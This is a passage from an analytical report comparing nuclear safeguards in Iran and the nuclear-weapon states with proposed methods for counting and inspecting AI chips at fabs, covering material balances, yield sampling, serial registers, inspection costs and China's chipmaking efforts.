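Inspectors who regained full access could count the installed and stored machines, and perhaps estimate the scrapped ones from debris, but they could not tell how many Iran had made since February 2021. Suppose Iran declared 5,000 new centrifuges and inspectors found 5,000. The count would match the declaration whether Iran had made 5,000 or had made 6,000 and moved 1,000 elsewhere, and more visits to the declared halls would not reveal the difference.

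The missing figure has to come from evidence about past production. Iran could hand over its workshop records and any surviving camera recordings, and inspectors could compare them with its purchases of carbon fibre and special steel, which would narrow the range of possible answers. But the recordings have a gap of almost a year from June 2022, Iran wrote the workshop records itself, and the strikes have given it a plausible explanation for missing machines and paperwork.

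Small errors in the centrifuge count matter because Iran's uranium is already highly enriched. Under ideal conditions, it takes only about 60 separative work units to turn uranium at 60 per cent into one significant quantity at 90 per cent. If each IR-2m centrifuge does 3 to 4 units a year, about 200 of them could do that work in a month. With an unverified stock at 60 per cent, an uncertainty of a few hundred machines is too large, though it might be tolerable in a country with only natural uranium.

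### Plants that inspectors had no right to enter

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never had to give the kind of access that Iran and North Korea agreed to and then withdrew. They have instead signed voluntary offer agreements, under which each state gives the IAEA a list of facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses which, if any, to inspect. The state can later take a facility off the list or withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA's conclusion for these states therefore covers only the material at the facilities it selected, and allows for lawful withdrawals.

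The offers grew out of complaints about fairness during the treaty negotiations in the 1960s. West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries objected that their companies would bear the cost of inspection and risk their trade secrets, while American and British competitors would not. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and by 1989 all five states had agreements in force.

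The IAEA has taken up few of these offers. The United States alone makes well over 200 civilian facilities eligible, but no American enrichment plant is on the agency's list. Much of the enrichment capacity on the list, including France's Georges Besse II, is there only because a nuclear-armed state agreed to it.

It makes sense for the IAEA to choose so few, because a state that may lawfully keep nuclear weapons, and can enrich uranium for them at a plant it never offered for inspection, has little need to divert any from a civilian plant. Inspectors' time is better spent in Japan, where they might discover a treaty violation, than in the United States, where they could at most show that some material had left a civilian site. The IAEA has mostly had other reasons for inspecting in the five states, such as gaining experience with a modern plant or treating commercial competitors alike. Urenco,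 for example, has enrichment plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and it would be odd to inspect only the German and Dutch ones.

This reasoning doesn't resolve the original complaint, because the states with the most nuclear weapons are still inspected the least. The reasoning also holds only because the treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons. An agreement that limited what its most powerful members could make would need a right to inspect their plants, since a state that chose which plants to list could leave out the most important one.

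### Targets and warnings

A state that declares its key plants also tells its enemies where they are. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at a site under IAEA safeguards, and Iran had declared all the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran now uses this as an argument against inspection. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes an Iranian statement that Iran had no guarantee that information from inspections, which would reach the United States as a member of the IAEA's Board, "would not be used for further attacks".

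The argument is partly right. Secrecy would not have protected the buildings, because outsiders had discovered Natanz and Fordow before Iran declared them. But a new inspection would reveal things satellites cannot, such as which tunnel holds the uranium and which halls are working again. Iran has a real security reason to withhold that information, but it would also withhold it if it were preparing to build a weapon.

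One partial remedy is a promise not to attack the plants. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the nuclear facilities it protects every January since 1992. IAEA members have passed resolutions calling attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, but the resolutions did not prevent the strikes on Iran.

The strikes greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, at least for a time, but they also made verification harder. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that the 60 per cent stock probably survived, and inspectors who had been checking it until that month no longer know where it is.

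When only a few sites are inspected, a state cannot cut off inspections unnoticed. An inspectorate with thousands of plants must expect some postponed visits and missing paperwork, most of it innocent. When North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon, the IAEA knew at once, and other governments had nearly four years before the first nuclear test. Governments got no such warning from plants built in secret, such as Natanz.

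Iran weakened the warning by reducing inspectors' access gradually. Each step was public, but none was as dramatic as an expulsion. When inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021, the loss seemed less important than it was because they could still enter Natanz and Fordow. Refusals became even harder to interpret after Iran was bombed in June 2025, because a government that has just been attacked may refuse inspectors whether or not it is hiding anything.

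Governments have also been slow to use the time a warning gives them. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council within about six weeks of the 2002 expulsion, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. With Iran, the Board waited almost 15 months after finding a breach. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the four Western powers, describes the delay as patience, intended to give Iran more chances to comply.

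The Board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, with 23 of its 35 members in favour and China, Russia and Niger against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that new penalties were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, although the Council's older sanctions resolutions had come back into force a year earlier. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but no rule sets a similar deadline for governments to respond once inspectors lose access.

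## What would these methods look like at AI chip plants?

No arms control agreement covers chip plants yet, so inspectors have no experience counting AI accelerators at the factory. Several researchers have described how methods from existing treaties might work there, and they largely agree on the tools. But they rarely estimate how many chips a dishonest operator could still hide, which is the starting question for nuclear safeguards.

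### What researchers have proposed

Baker set out an early scheme in 2023, and it remains one of the most detailed. He offers it to show that inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to chips, not as a policy recommendation. Governments would declare every advanced AI chip and every machine that makes them. Inspectors would then look for three kinds of secret production:

- A plant might declare its machines but understate their output. Inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supplies, check what the plant buys, and monitor everything that leaves through its gates.
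- A declared plant might contain undeclared machines. Inspectors would search for them, compare the building with its drawings to find hidden rooms, and watch the gates for machine parts coming in.
- A state might build a secret plant. Finding it would take intelligence work, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against anyone secretly holding large numbers of AI chips, and tentatively judges the system highly reliable. He bases this judgment partly on the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control, but nobody has tried them at a chip plant.

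*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler check on output. Inspectors would measure a plant's floor area or count its lithography machines to work out the most it could produce. Because this gives an upper limit, it would expose a plant that claimed to be half its real size, but not one that told a small lie about its output. If an agreement required chips to have particular security features, inspectors could also examine sample chips partway through production.

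Scher and Thiergart would have companies register their plants and document each transfer of components between them. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant had the capacity it claimed and made no unauthorised chips. Scher and Thiergart rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year. They are less sure about Baker's idea of tracking purchases of raw materials, because the materials may not be specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. At a single plant, inspectors could still compare the number of blank wafers delivered with the number the plant said it had used.

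The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would track each new chip until its owner installed it in a declared data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

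However, the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written. It does suggest that inspectors could get into plants in Taiwan, where TSMC is based, under an arrangement like the one the IAEA uses there. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

Other recent work concentrates on what happens after chips leave the plant. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on checking what chips compute. One of its schemes would install verification hardware in data centres and run confidential checks in a separate data centre that all sides trusted. These checks would cover only the chips that inspectors knew about, so the scheme would still need a reliable chip count from another source.

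*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms, many of them built into the chips, and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting chips at the plant would not require waiting for a new chip design.

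| Proposal | What inspectors would check at chip plants | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Output of machines, purchases, hidden machines and rooms, traffic through the gates | Instruments on machines, inspections, permanent monitoring of the gates |
| Wasil and colleagues | Maximum capacity, security features in sample chips | Visits or a continuous presence |
| Scher and Thiergart | Claimed capacity, inventories, chip designs, transfers between plants | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, a small group of experts for designs |
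| Scher and colleagues | Every AI chip, from fabrication to installation | Left to an annex |

### A material balance for chips

Inspectors could account for chips much as they do for uranium, but in items instead of kilograms. The example below follows one year's production at an imaginary fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, with 60 large processors on each. For simplicity, it assumes that no wafers break, packaging damages nothing, stocks do not change, and each accelerator contains one processor and six stacks of memory.

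| Step | What should balance | Operator's figures for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers | 240,000 wafers started and finished |
| Testing | Processors on finished wafers = working processors + rejects | 14.4 million = 10.08 million + 4.32 million |
| Packaging | Processors received = processors packaged + processors damaged + increase in stock, with a similar account for memory | 10.08 million processors and 60.48 million memory stacks |
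| Shipping | Accelerators packaged = accelerators shipped + accelerators scrapped + increase in stock | 10.08 million accelerators |

Testing is the weakest point. Tiny defects ruin many of the processors on a wafer, and engineers call the share that works the yield. The operator in this example reports a yield of 70 per cent. If the true yield is 73 per cent, the number of working processors missing from the accounts is

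14,400,000 × (0.73 − 0.70) = 432,000

Baker assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. The hidden processors would be enough for four violations even at the upper end of that range. But a three-percentage-point difference in yield would not look suspicious by itself, because yields rise as engineers solve problems and fall when something goes wrong.

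Estimating a plant's capacity would not be enough to verify its production. Even if inspectors could estimate the fab's maximum output to within 10 per cent from its floor area and machines, they could still be off by up to 1.4 million processors a year.

The yield gap resembles the material unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant but has a different cause. Even an honest operator at Rokkasho could not know exactly how much plutonium was in the tanks. A fab's operator tests the processors and knows which ones work, so only the inspectors are uncertain, and they can reduce that uncertainty by checking the rejects.

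In the example, the operator declares 4.32 million rejects, but a tenth of them work. If the working ones are still among the rejects, inspectors who retested 22 chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one working processor, and retesting 44 would raise the chance to 99 per cent. An operator who had already removed the working processors would be 432,000 rejects short and would have to replace them with something else.

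This check works only if the plant keeps its rejects until inspectors have counted them and watched their destruction. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to treat broken or defective AI chips as working ones until the agreement's technical body has certified their destruction. Applying this rule to bare processors at a fab would remove most of the benefit of lying about yield.

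Some disputes would remain, because whether a processor counts as "working" is partly a commercial decision. Chip companies often sell processors with a few faulty sections switched off, so an operator could change the yield by several percentage points just by changing the standard for a working processor. An agreement would need its own definition of a reject, perhaps based on how much computing the processor can still do.

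An operator could also report the yield honestly but run extra wafers that never appear in the records. Making 432,000 working processors this way would take about 9,900 extra wafers a year, or roughly 820 a month, which would put the plant 4 per cent above its declared number of wafers. Retesting rejects would not reveal the extra wafers. Inspectors would need counters on the machines, as Baker proposes, or records of how many blank wafers the plant received.

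### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Turning the 432,000 hidden processors in the example into finished accelerators would take about 2.6 million memory stacks, or 4.3 per cent of the number the packaging plant declares. If inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent of the stacks, the missing memory would be enough for only about 100,000 accelerators. With 0.1 per cent missing, it would be enough for about 10,000, the lower end of Baker's range.

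Memory makers could also misreport their yields. A state that controlled both processor and memory plants could make their records match, so comparing the records is most useful when different companies, preferably in different countries, make the two kinds of chip. The OPCW already compares two governments' records for each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical.

Inspectors could make another count at packaging, the first step where AI chips are easy to recognise. Before that, they would have to rely on the design files or the records for each wafer to tell AI processors from other chips.

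From packaging onwards, each accelerator can carry its own number, which makes it much easier to account for than plutonium. Inspectors cannot label a gram of plutonium nitrate and ask to see the same gram next year. With chips, they can choose numbers from a register and ask the owners to produce the matching items. If *M* of the *N* registered chips are missing, the number they must check for a probability *p* of noticing is

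n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker adapted this formula from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit. If 10,000 of the year's 10.08 million accelerators have disappeared, checking about 2,320 chosen at random gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 100,000 have disappeared, checking about 230 is enough. Recounting can also correct a wrong count, whereas repeated measurements of plutonium keep the same systematic error.

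The register cannot reveal a chip that nobody entered in it. Inspectors would therefore have to see the numbers being assigned, or control the equipment that assigns them. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a determined state could defeat basic serial numbers by putting the same number on two chips and showing inspectors whichever one they asked for. They suggest identifying each chip by a secret cryptographic key or by tiny physical irregularities that are very hard to reproduce. They estimate that a secure version would take one to three years to develop.

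Inspectors also need finished chips to stay in one place long enough to be checked. Baker borrows the holding period from the mailbox system for uranium cylinders and applies it to data centres and warehouses. The draft agreement would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If the imaginary plant gave notice only when it finished each accelerator, nearly 390,000 would be waiting in its warehouse at any time. It could avoid most of that delay by giving notice earlier, based on its production schedule.

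### What inspectors could see in a clean room

A fab's secrets include the settings for each production step, the yield, the volume each customer orders and the chip designs, which often belong to the customers. Inspectors counting chips do not need most of this information. As with centrifuges, much of the valuable knowledge is inside machines that inspectors can leave closed.

Unannounced visits could work well at a fab, because wafers spend a long time there. If each wafer takes three months to pass through the plant, an operator who started 820 undeclared wafers a month would have nearly 2,500 in the building at any moment, among 60,000 declared ones. Inspectors who picked 58 wafers at random and compared them with the plant's records would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared wafer. If visits were never more than three months apart, every undeclared wafer would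 be in the building during at least one of them. At a large enrichment plant, by contrast, an operator could make enough material for several weapons between visits.

The IAEA's two-hour limit might need to be adjusted because dust can ruin wafers, so inspectors would have to put on protective clothing and clean their instruments before entering. While they did this, an operator might move undeclared wafers to another room. Inspectors could prevent this by sealing the exits and storerooms as soon as they arrived. They could then follow a fixed route, with covers over the screens that display machine settings.

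Visits would be less useful for catching finished processors, which can leave at any time. Guards at the gates might also miss them. The treaty that put American inspectors at Votkinsk let them weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. But if each of the 432,000 hidden processors covers 8 square centimetres and is 0.8 millimetres thick, together they would fill less than a third of a cubic metre. Gate monitoring would be much better at detecting the delivery of an undeclared lithography machine. To track the processors, inspectors would need cameras and seals in the rooms where staff test, store and pack them.

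Sealed instruments could monitor a plant between inspectors' visits. A counter on a machine could record how many wafers went through it without recording the temperature, the gases or the pattern. Ansari argues that AI verification hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's is, because making it tamper-proof is unrealistic. An inspector could then treat a broken seal on a counter as a reason to visit, even without knowing what the operator had done.

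The yield is harder to protect, because anyone who knows both the number of wafers and the number of working processors can calculate it. A sealed computer could compare both figures with the number of processors sent for packaging and report only whether the accounts matched, much like the two-bit messages that Goldston and colleagues proposed for enrichment plants. But inspectors would then depend on instruments they did not own, as they did at Rokkasho. They would also still need to retest some rejects themselves, and a large enough sample would give them a rough idea of the yield.

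| Method | What inspectors would learn | What the owner could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits on a fixed route | Whether undeclared wafers or machines are present | Machine settings and the inside of machines |
| Sealed counters on machines | How many wafers each machine has processed | How the machine processes them |
| Sealed computer for the accounts | Whether wafers, processors, rejects and shipments match | The yield and each customer's orders |
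| Design review by a few experts | Whether a chip has the features the agreement requires | The design, from everyone except those experts |

Chip designs need strict protection only if the agreement covers what is inside the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could review designs under strong security, then test a few finished chips to confirm that they match the designs. This would let each country's experts study some of the other's most valuable technology. Baker says inspectors might also examine the chip-making machines, but expects this to be harder, more disruptive and riskier for secrets than inspecting chips soon after production. An agreement that only limited or registered the number of accelerators could avoid both design reviews and machine inspections.

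Wasil and colleagues recognise that inspectors may have to accept limited access so that companies can protect trade secrets. Most of the important chip plants are already running, so negotiators would have to fit inspection routes and instruments around existing production lines.

### Could an agreement cap output?

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit should allow for the replacement of old chips and modest growth, but prevent a stockpile that would help a state after it left the agreement. The draft does not include a number.

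The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne cap is easy to check because most states need far less than a tonne. But chip makers would probably produce as many accelerators as a cap allowed. If the cap were 10.08 million a year, the operator in the example would exceed it by only 4.3 per cent. Inspectors would need accounts accurate enough to detect that difference, so the cap would not save them much work.

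The cap would also have to be high. If the world used 40 million accelerators and each lasted four years, owners would need 10 million new ones a year just to replace old ones. At that rate, the industry would make 100,000 accelerators, the upper end of Baker's range, in less than four days. A cap would limit how many chips states could accumulate while they complied, but it would do little to slow a state that took over its plants and kept the output.

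Negotiators could instead limit equipment, as the Convention does with reaction vessels. Inspectors would then only need to confirm that a plant was too small to exceed its quota, and the estimate of capacity from floor area and lithography machines would suit this task well. But many fabs also make other chips. One that mostly produced smartphone processors could have several times the capacity its AI quota required. Limiting packaging equipment might work better if companies could not easily convert other packaging lines to make accelerators.

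A complete ban on new AI chips would be easier to verify, because any newly made accelerator would be evidence of a violation, much as a nerve agent is when inspectors find it outside a declared site. Scher and colleagues mention a ban as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each fab had closed or made only other chips. Ansari cites earlier work on using electricity consumption to check that a fab has shut down, but electricity meters would probably not show whether a working fab was making AI processors or phone chips. A ban would also prevent companies from making chips for uses that the agreement allows, which is why the draft calls for monitoring instead.

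### What inspection might cost

Baker compares the burden of inspecting AI chips with the one states already accept from the IAEA. He uses three rough measures and warns against treating the results as robust predictions.

| Measure | IAEA | AI chips | Main assumptions for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | About 2,900 | Roughly similar | At most 1,000 large data centres, and few advanced fabs |
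| Items examined a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 | 2.5 billion chips in use, 10,000 to 100,000 needed for a violation, 90 per cent chance of detection |
| Loss of world economic output | 0.002 per cent | 0.006 per cent | AI chips produce all of the world's output, and each check stops 100 chips for a day |

The last estimate follows from the sampling formula. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation that involves *M* chips, inspectors need to examine a share of about 2.3/*M* of all chips, however many there are. If *M* is 10,000, that is 0.023 per cent. The lost output is then

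0.023% × 100 / 365 ≈ 0.006%

If world output is about $100 trillion a year, this loss comes to $6 billion, far more than the IAEA's verification budget. But Baker deliberately overstates the loss by assuming that AI chips produce all of the world's output. If they produced 1 per cent of it, the loss would be about $60 million.

His calculation is mainly about data centres. For fabs, he assumes that inspectors can check output without stopping production, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. At the imaginary plant, a one-day stoppage would delay about 27,600 accelerators. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators at around $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the delayed accelerators would be worth about $860 million. The draft's rule that a plant must stop until inspectors can monitor it would therefore give the owner a strong reason to cooperate, but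 would also make any mistake by the inspectors very expensive.

Baker does not estimate how many staff it would take to keep inspectors at chip plants permanently. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An inspector who works 44 weeks of 40 hours covers 1,760 of them, so each post needs five inspectors. Suppose every plant has two posts, one for the production line and one for testing, packing and the exits. Suppose the inspectorate also employs one technician or analyst for every two inspectors, and each employee costs €200,000 a year.

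| Plants | Inspectors | Total staff | Staff cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 150 | €30 million |
| 20 | 200 | 300 | €60 million |
| 40 | 400 | 600 | €120 million |

The number of plants is the least certain of these figures. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, but memory and packaging plants would add to the total. With 20 plants, the staff would cost about a third of what the IAEA spends on verification from its regular budget, and nearly twice what the OPCW spends. Instruments, secure computers and data-centre inspections would cost extra.

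Existing inspectorates have very different staffing levels. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear safety regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Doing the same at 20 chip plants would take only 40 people, but two inspectors per plant could not cover nights and weekends. Placing 30 inspectors at each plant, as at Votkinsk, would take 600 people.

The industry could afford even the larger number of inspectors. Employing 600 of them, with 300 technicians and analysts to support them, would cost €180 million a year. If the 20 plants together made 10 million accelerators a year, that would be €18 per accelerator, when an H100 sold for about $31,000 in 2025. Under the draft agreement, however, the members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget, so the United States and China, rather than the companies, would at first pay for all the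 inspectors, including those in Taiwan.

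## Which differences between chips, fissile material and nerve agents weaken the comparison?

In 2023 academics, companies and world leaders, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, proposed an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would set standards for advanced AI and check compliance. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) supports the idea and groups the objections into three: that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has failed.

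The objection that AI is software has little force at a chip plant, because the chips that train a model are physical objects. Disagreement about the danger affects whether governments sign an agreement, and the IAEA's failures mostly involved secret plants rather than declared ones. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, observes that critics usually reject the comparison in general terms, and instead examines 24 IAEA tools one at a time. Comparing chips with fissile material and nerve agents one difference at a time gives a mixed result, because some of the differences make chips easier to control.

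### Hiding a plant

A chip plant would probably be much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant or a chemical laboratory. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. According to Belfield, each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

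| | Nerve-agent laboratory | Centrifuge plant of Fordow's planned size | Advanced chip line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | At a lawful facility, large vessels totalling at most 500 litres | About 3,000 centrifuges, or 600 to 800 better ones | Many kinds of specialised machine; an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes |
| Power | An ordinary building's supply | Probably under 100 kilowatts for the centrifuges | About a megawatt for a single EUV machine |
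| Suppliers | Ordinary laboratory suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled item | 1 to 3 companies at many steps |
| Staff | A small team | Specialists, some of whom started from Khan's designs | Thousands of engineers in China's effort to replace foreign technology |

The power figures are rough. By a commonly cited estimate, modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, so a plant doing 2,400 units a year would need about 14 kilowatts on average. Iran's older machines probably use more, but even at five times that rate the plant would need only about 70 kilowatts.

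A secret chip plant could be much smaller than a commercial fab because it would not have to make a profit, so size is less of a safeguard than the comparison suggests. Suppose a hidden line put 60 processors on each wafer and only a tenth worked. Making 100,000 working processors, the upper end of Baker's range for a serious violation, would take about 1,400 wafers a month for a year, or 7 per cent of the monthly wafer starts at the imaginary fab in the previous section. The main obstacle is that even a small line needs nearly every kind of machine that a large one has. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory and a packaging line.

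### What China has kept out of sight

China has already built a prototype EUV machine in secret. A team of former ASML engineers finished it in Shenzhen in early 2025. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), recruits worked under false names, and the project used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated extreme ultraviolet light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

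So the secret lasted until the machine was running, but it came out years before the machine was likely to produce anything. Outside experts are more sceptical about the schedule and, when the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source in 2026, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that they also suspected the publicity was partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax export controls.

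AI chips can also be made without EUV. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation, can make 7-nanometre-class chips by printing one layer in several passes. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s (*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, 2026). The forecast could still be right about commercial scale, since James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at about five machines a year against ASML's 130. But a few machines might be enough for a small secret production line.

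Foreign suppliers still matter to Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is testing a Chinese deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine that reportedly contains lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources for this. If the report is correct, China still needs foreign lenses, but Zeiss has lost track of some of those it sold.

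Chip plants are easier to spot than to attribute to an owner. An industry association warned that the Chinese electronics company Huawei had a secret network of five fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. Satellite images later showed a large chip complex in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, under construction since 2022, according to Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The Financial Times called Huawei the key player behind three sites there, but sources cited by DIGITIMES thought that a plant the newspaper had attributed to Huawei probably belonged to another company. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the alleged network had grown to at least 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts. Huawei denies that the network exists.

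Outsiders therefore know where many of the buildings are but disagree about who controls them and what they make. An agreement could avoid the dispute over ownership by requiring states to declare every building that contains certain machines, whoever owns it. A small production line in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a harder problem than Guanlan.

The advantage may also shrink, because the export controls that now help limit the number of plants could later increase it. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation.

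### Products made for sale

Companies make AI accelerators by the million and sell them lawfully, so finding one does not by itself prove a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present, and that some earlier inspection procedures did not require such a judgement.

This objection is strong against the comparison with nerve agents but weaker against the one with uranium, because low-enriched uranium is also an ordinary commercial product. Inspectors who find a cylinder of it check whether the operator has declared it, not whether it is dangerous. Similarly, if an agreement required owners to register every accelerator, an unregistered one would be evidence of a violation regardless of its use.

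Nor is the volume unusual by nuclear standards. What matters for accounting is how large a serious loss is compared with a plant's total output:

| Plant | Yearly output | Loss to detect | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokkasho at full capacity | 8,000 kg of plutonium | 8 kg | 0.1% |
| 1,000-tonne enrichment plant | 7,000 kg of uranium-235 in product | 75 kg | 1.1% |
| Imaginary chip plant | 10.08 million accelerators | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% to 1% |

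The shares are similar, and accelerators are easier to count.

A register would also make recruitment easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that had to judge what AI systems could do would compete for those engineers, but one that counted wafers and serial numbers would mostly need people who understand chip factories, who should be cheaper to hire.

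### Chips already sold

Cameras at a packaging plant cannot record accelerators that left before the cameras were installed. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when a state first declares its stock. With nuclear material, an error in that declaration can matter indefinitely, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium remain usable far longer than any treaty is likely to last.

Chips age, which helps verification because owners replace them. If owners replaced a quarter of their accelerators each year and the agreement registered only new ones, half of those in use would be on the register after two years and all of them after four. But owners usually replace chips while they still work, because newer ones are cheaper to run. A government hiding 100,000 unregistered chips could keep them running for longer.

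The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with existing chips in data centres. Members would accept continuous on-site checks of total chip use at declared clusters. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The draft presents continued use under supervision as a reason for countries to join.

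Undeclared clusters would need a separate search. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using infrared satellite images, news reports, social media and visits to suspect sites, as well as checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

The existing stock of chips therefore means that inspectors would have to cover more than a few sites, at least at first. On Baker's assumption, they would have up to 1,000 large data centres to cover, which is closer to the IAEA's 724 nuclear facilities than to the OPCW's 28 Schedule 1 sites. Once the old chips had worn out, factory records would cover nearly all chips in lawful use.

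### No dust to swipe

Samples of uranium and plutonium gave inspectors key evidence at Fordow and Yongbyon, but AI chips leave no comparable residue. A swipe sample from the packaging line would not reveal an undeclared batch that the operator made and moved out last month.

Krawec acknowledges that many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material but notes that several do not. One is the agency's database of open sources, which collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks each item by relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it. Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Journalists and analysts have already used similar evidence to study the Guanlan plants.

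A chip also carries some evidence of where it was made. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that analysts who took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor traced it to a 7-nanometre-class process at SMIC. Inspectors who found an unregistered accelerator could probably narrow down which plant made it. But they would need the chip itself, whereas a swipe sample can reveal uranium that is no longer there.

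Uranium in a cylinder always emits gamma rays, but accelerators give off heat only when they are in use, not when they are stored in a warehouse. If each accelerator draws about a kilowatt, 10,000 of them draw 10 megawatts, and infrared images might show the building that contains them. Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for such detection.

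### Phone chips from the same line

Huawei's own plant at Guanlan is meant to produce both phone processors and its Ascend AI processors, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*. Centrifuges can also make either a lawful or a forbidden product, but inspectors can tell which with a detector on the pipe. An operator can switch a lithography machine from phone chips to AI chips by changing the masks, the patterned plates that carry the circuit design, and a counter on the machine would record the same number of wafers either way.

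*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed in place and distinctive. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. A fab that makes several kinds of chip is probably closer to the fermenter.

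Because of this mixture, a phone company whose chips pass through an inspected fab would risk exposing its designs and order volumes without getting anything in return. Daley describes how such fears can create a cycle in which owners limit what inspectors may see, doubts remain, and the other side's politicians demand more intrusive inspection. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive verification.

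Daley proposes that inspectors collect only what they need to check compliance, in a way that lets the inspected party confirm what the inspectors recorded and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI computing against a hostile state. It may be easier at fabs, since inspectors mainly need counts. Inspectors could also register and seal the masks for AI processors, and rely more on packaging and memory plants, which handle fewer unrelated products.

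### When fewer chips are enough

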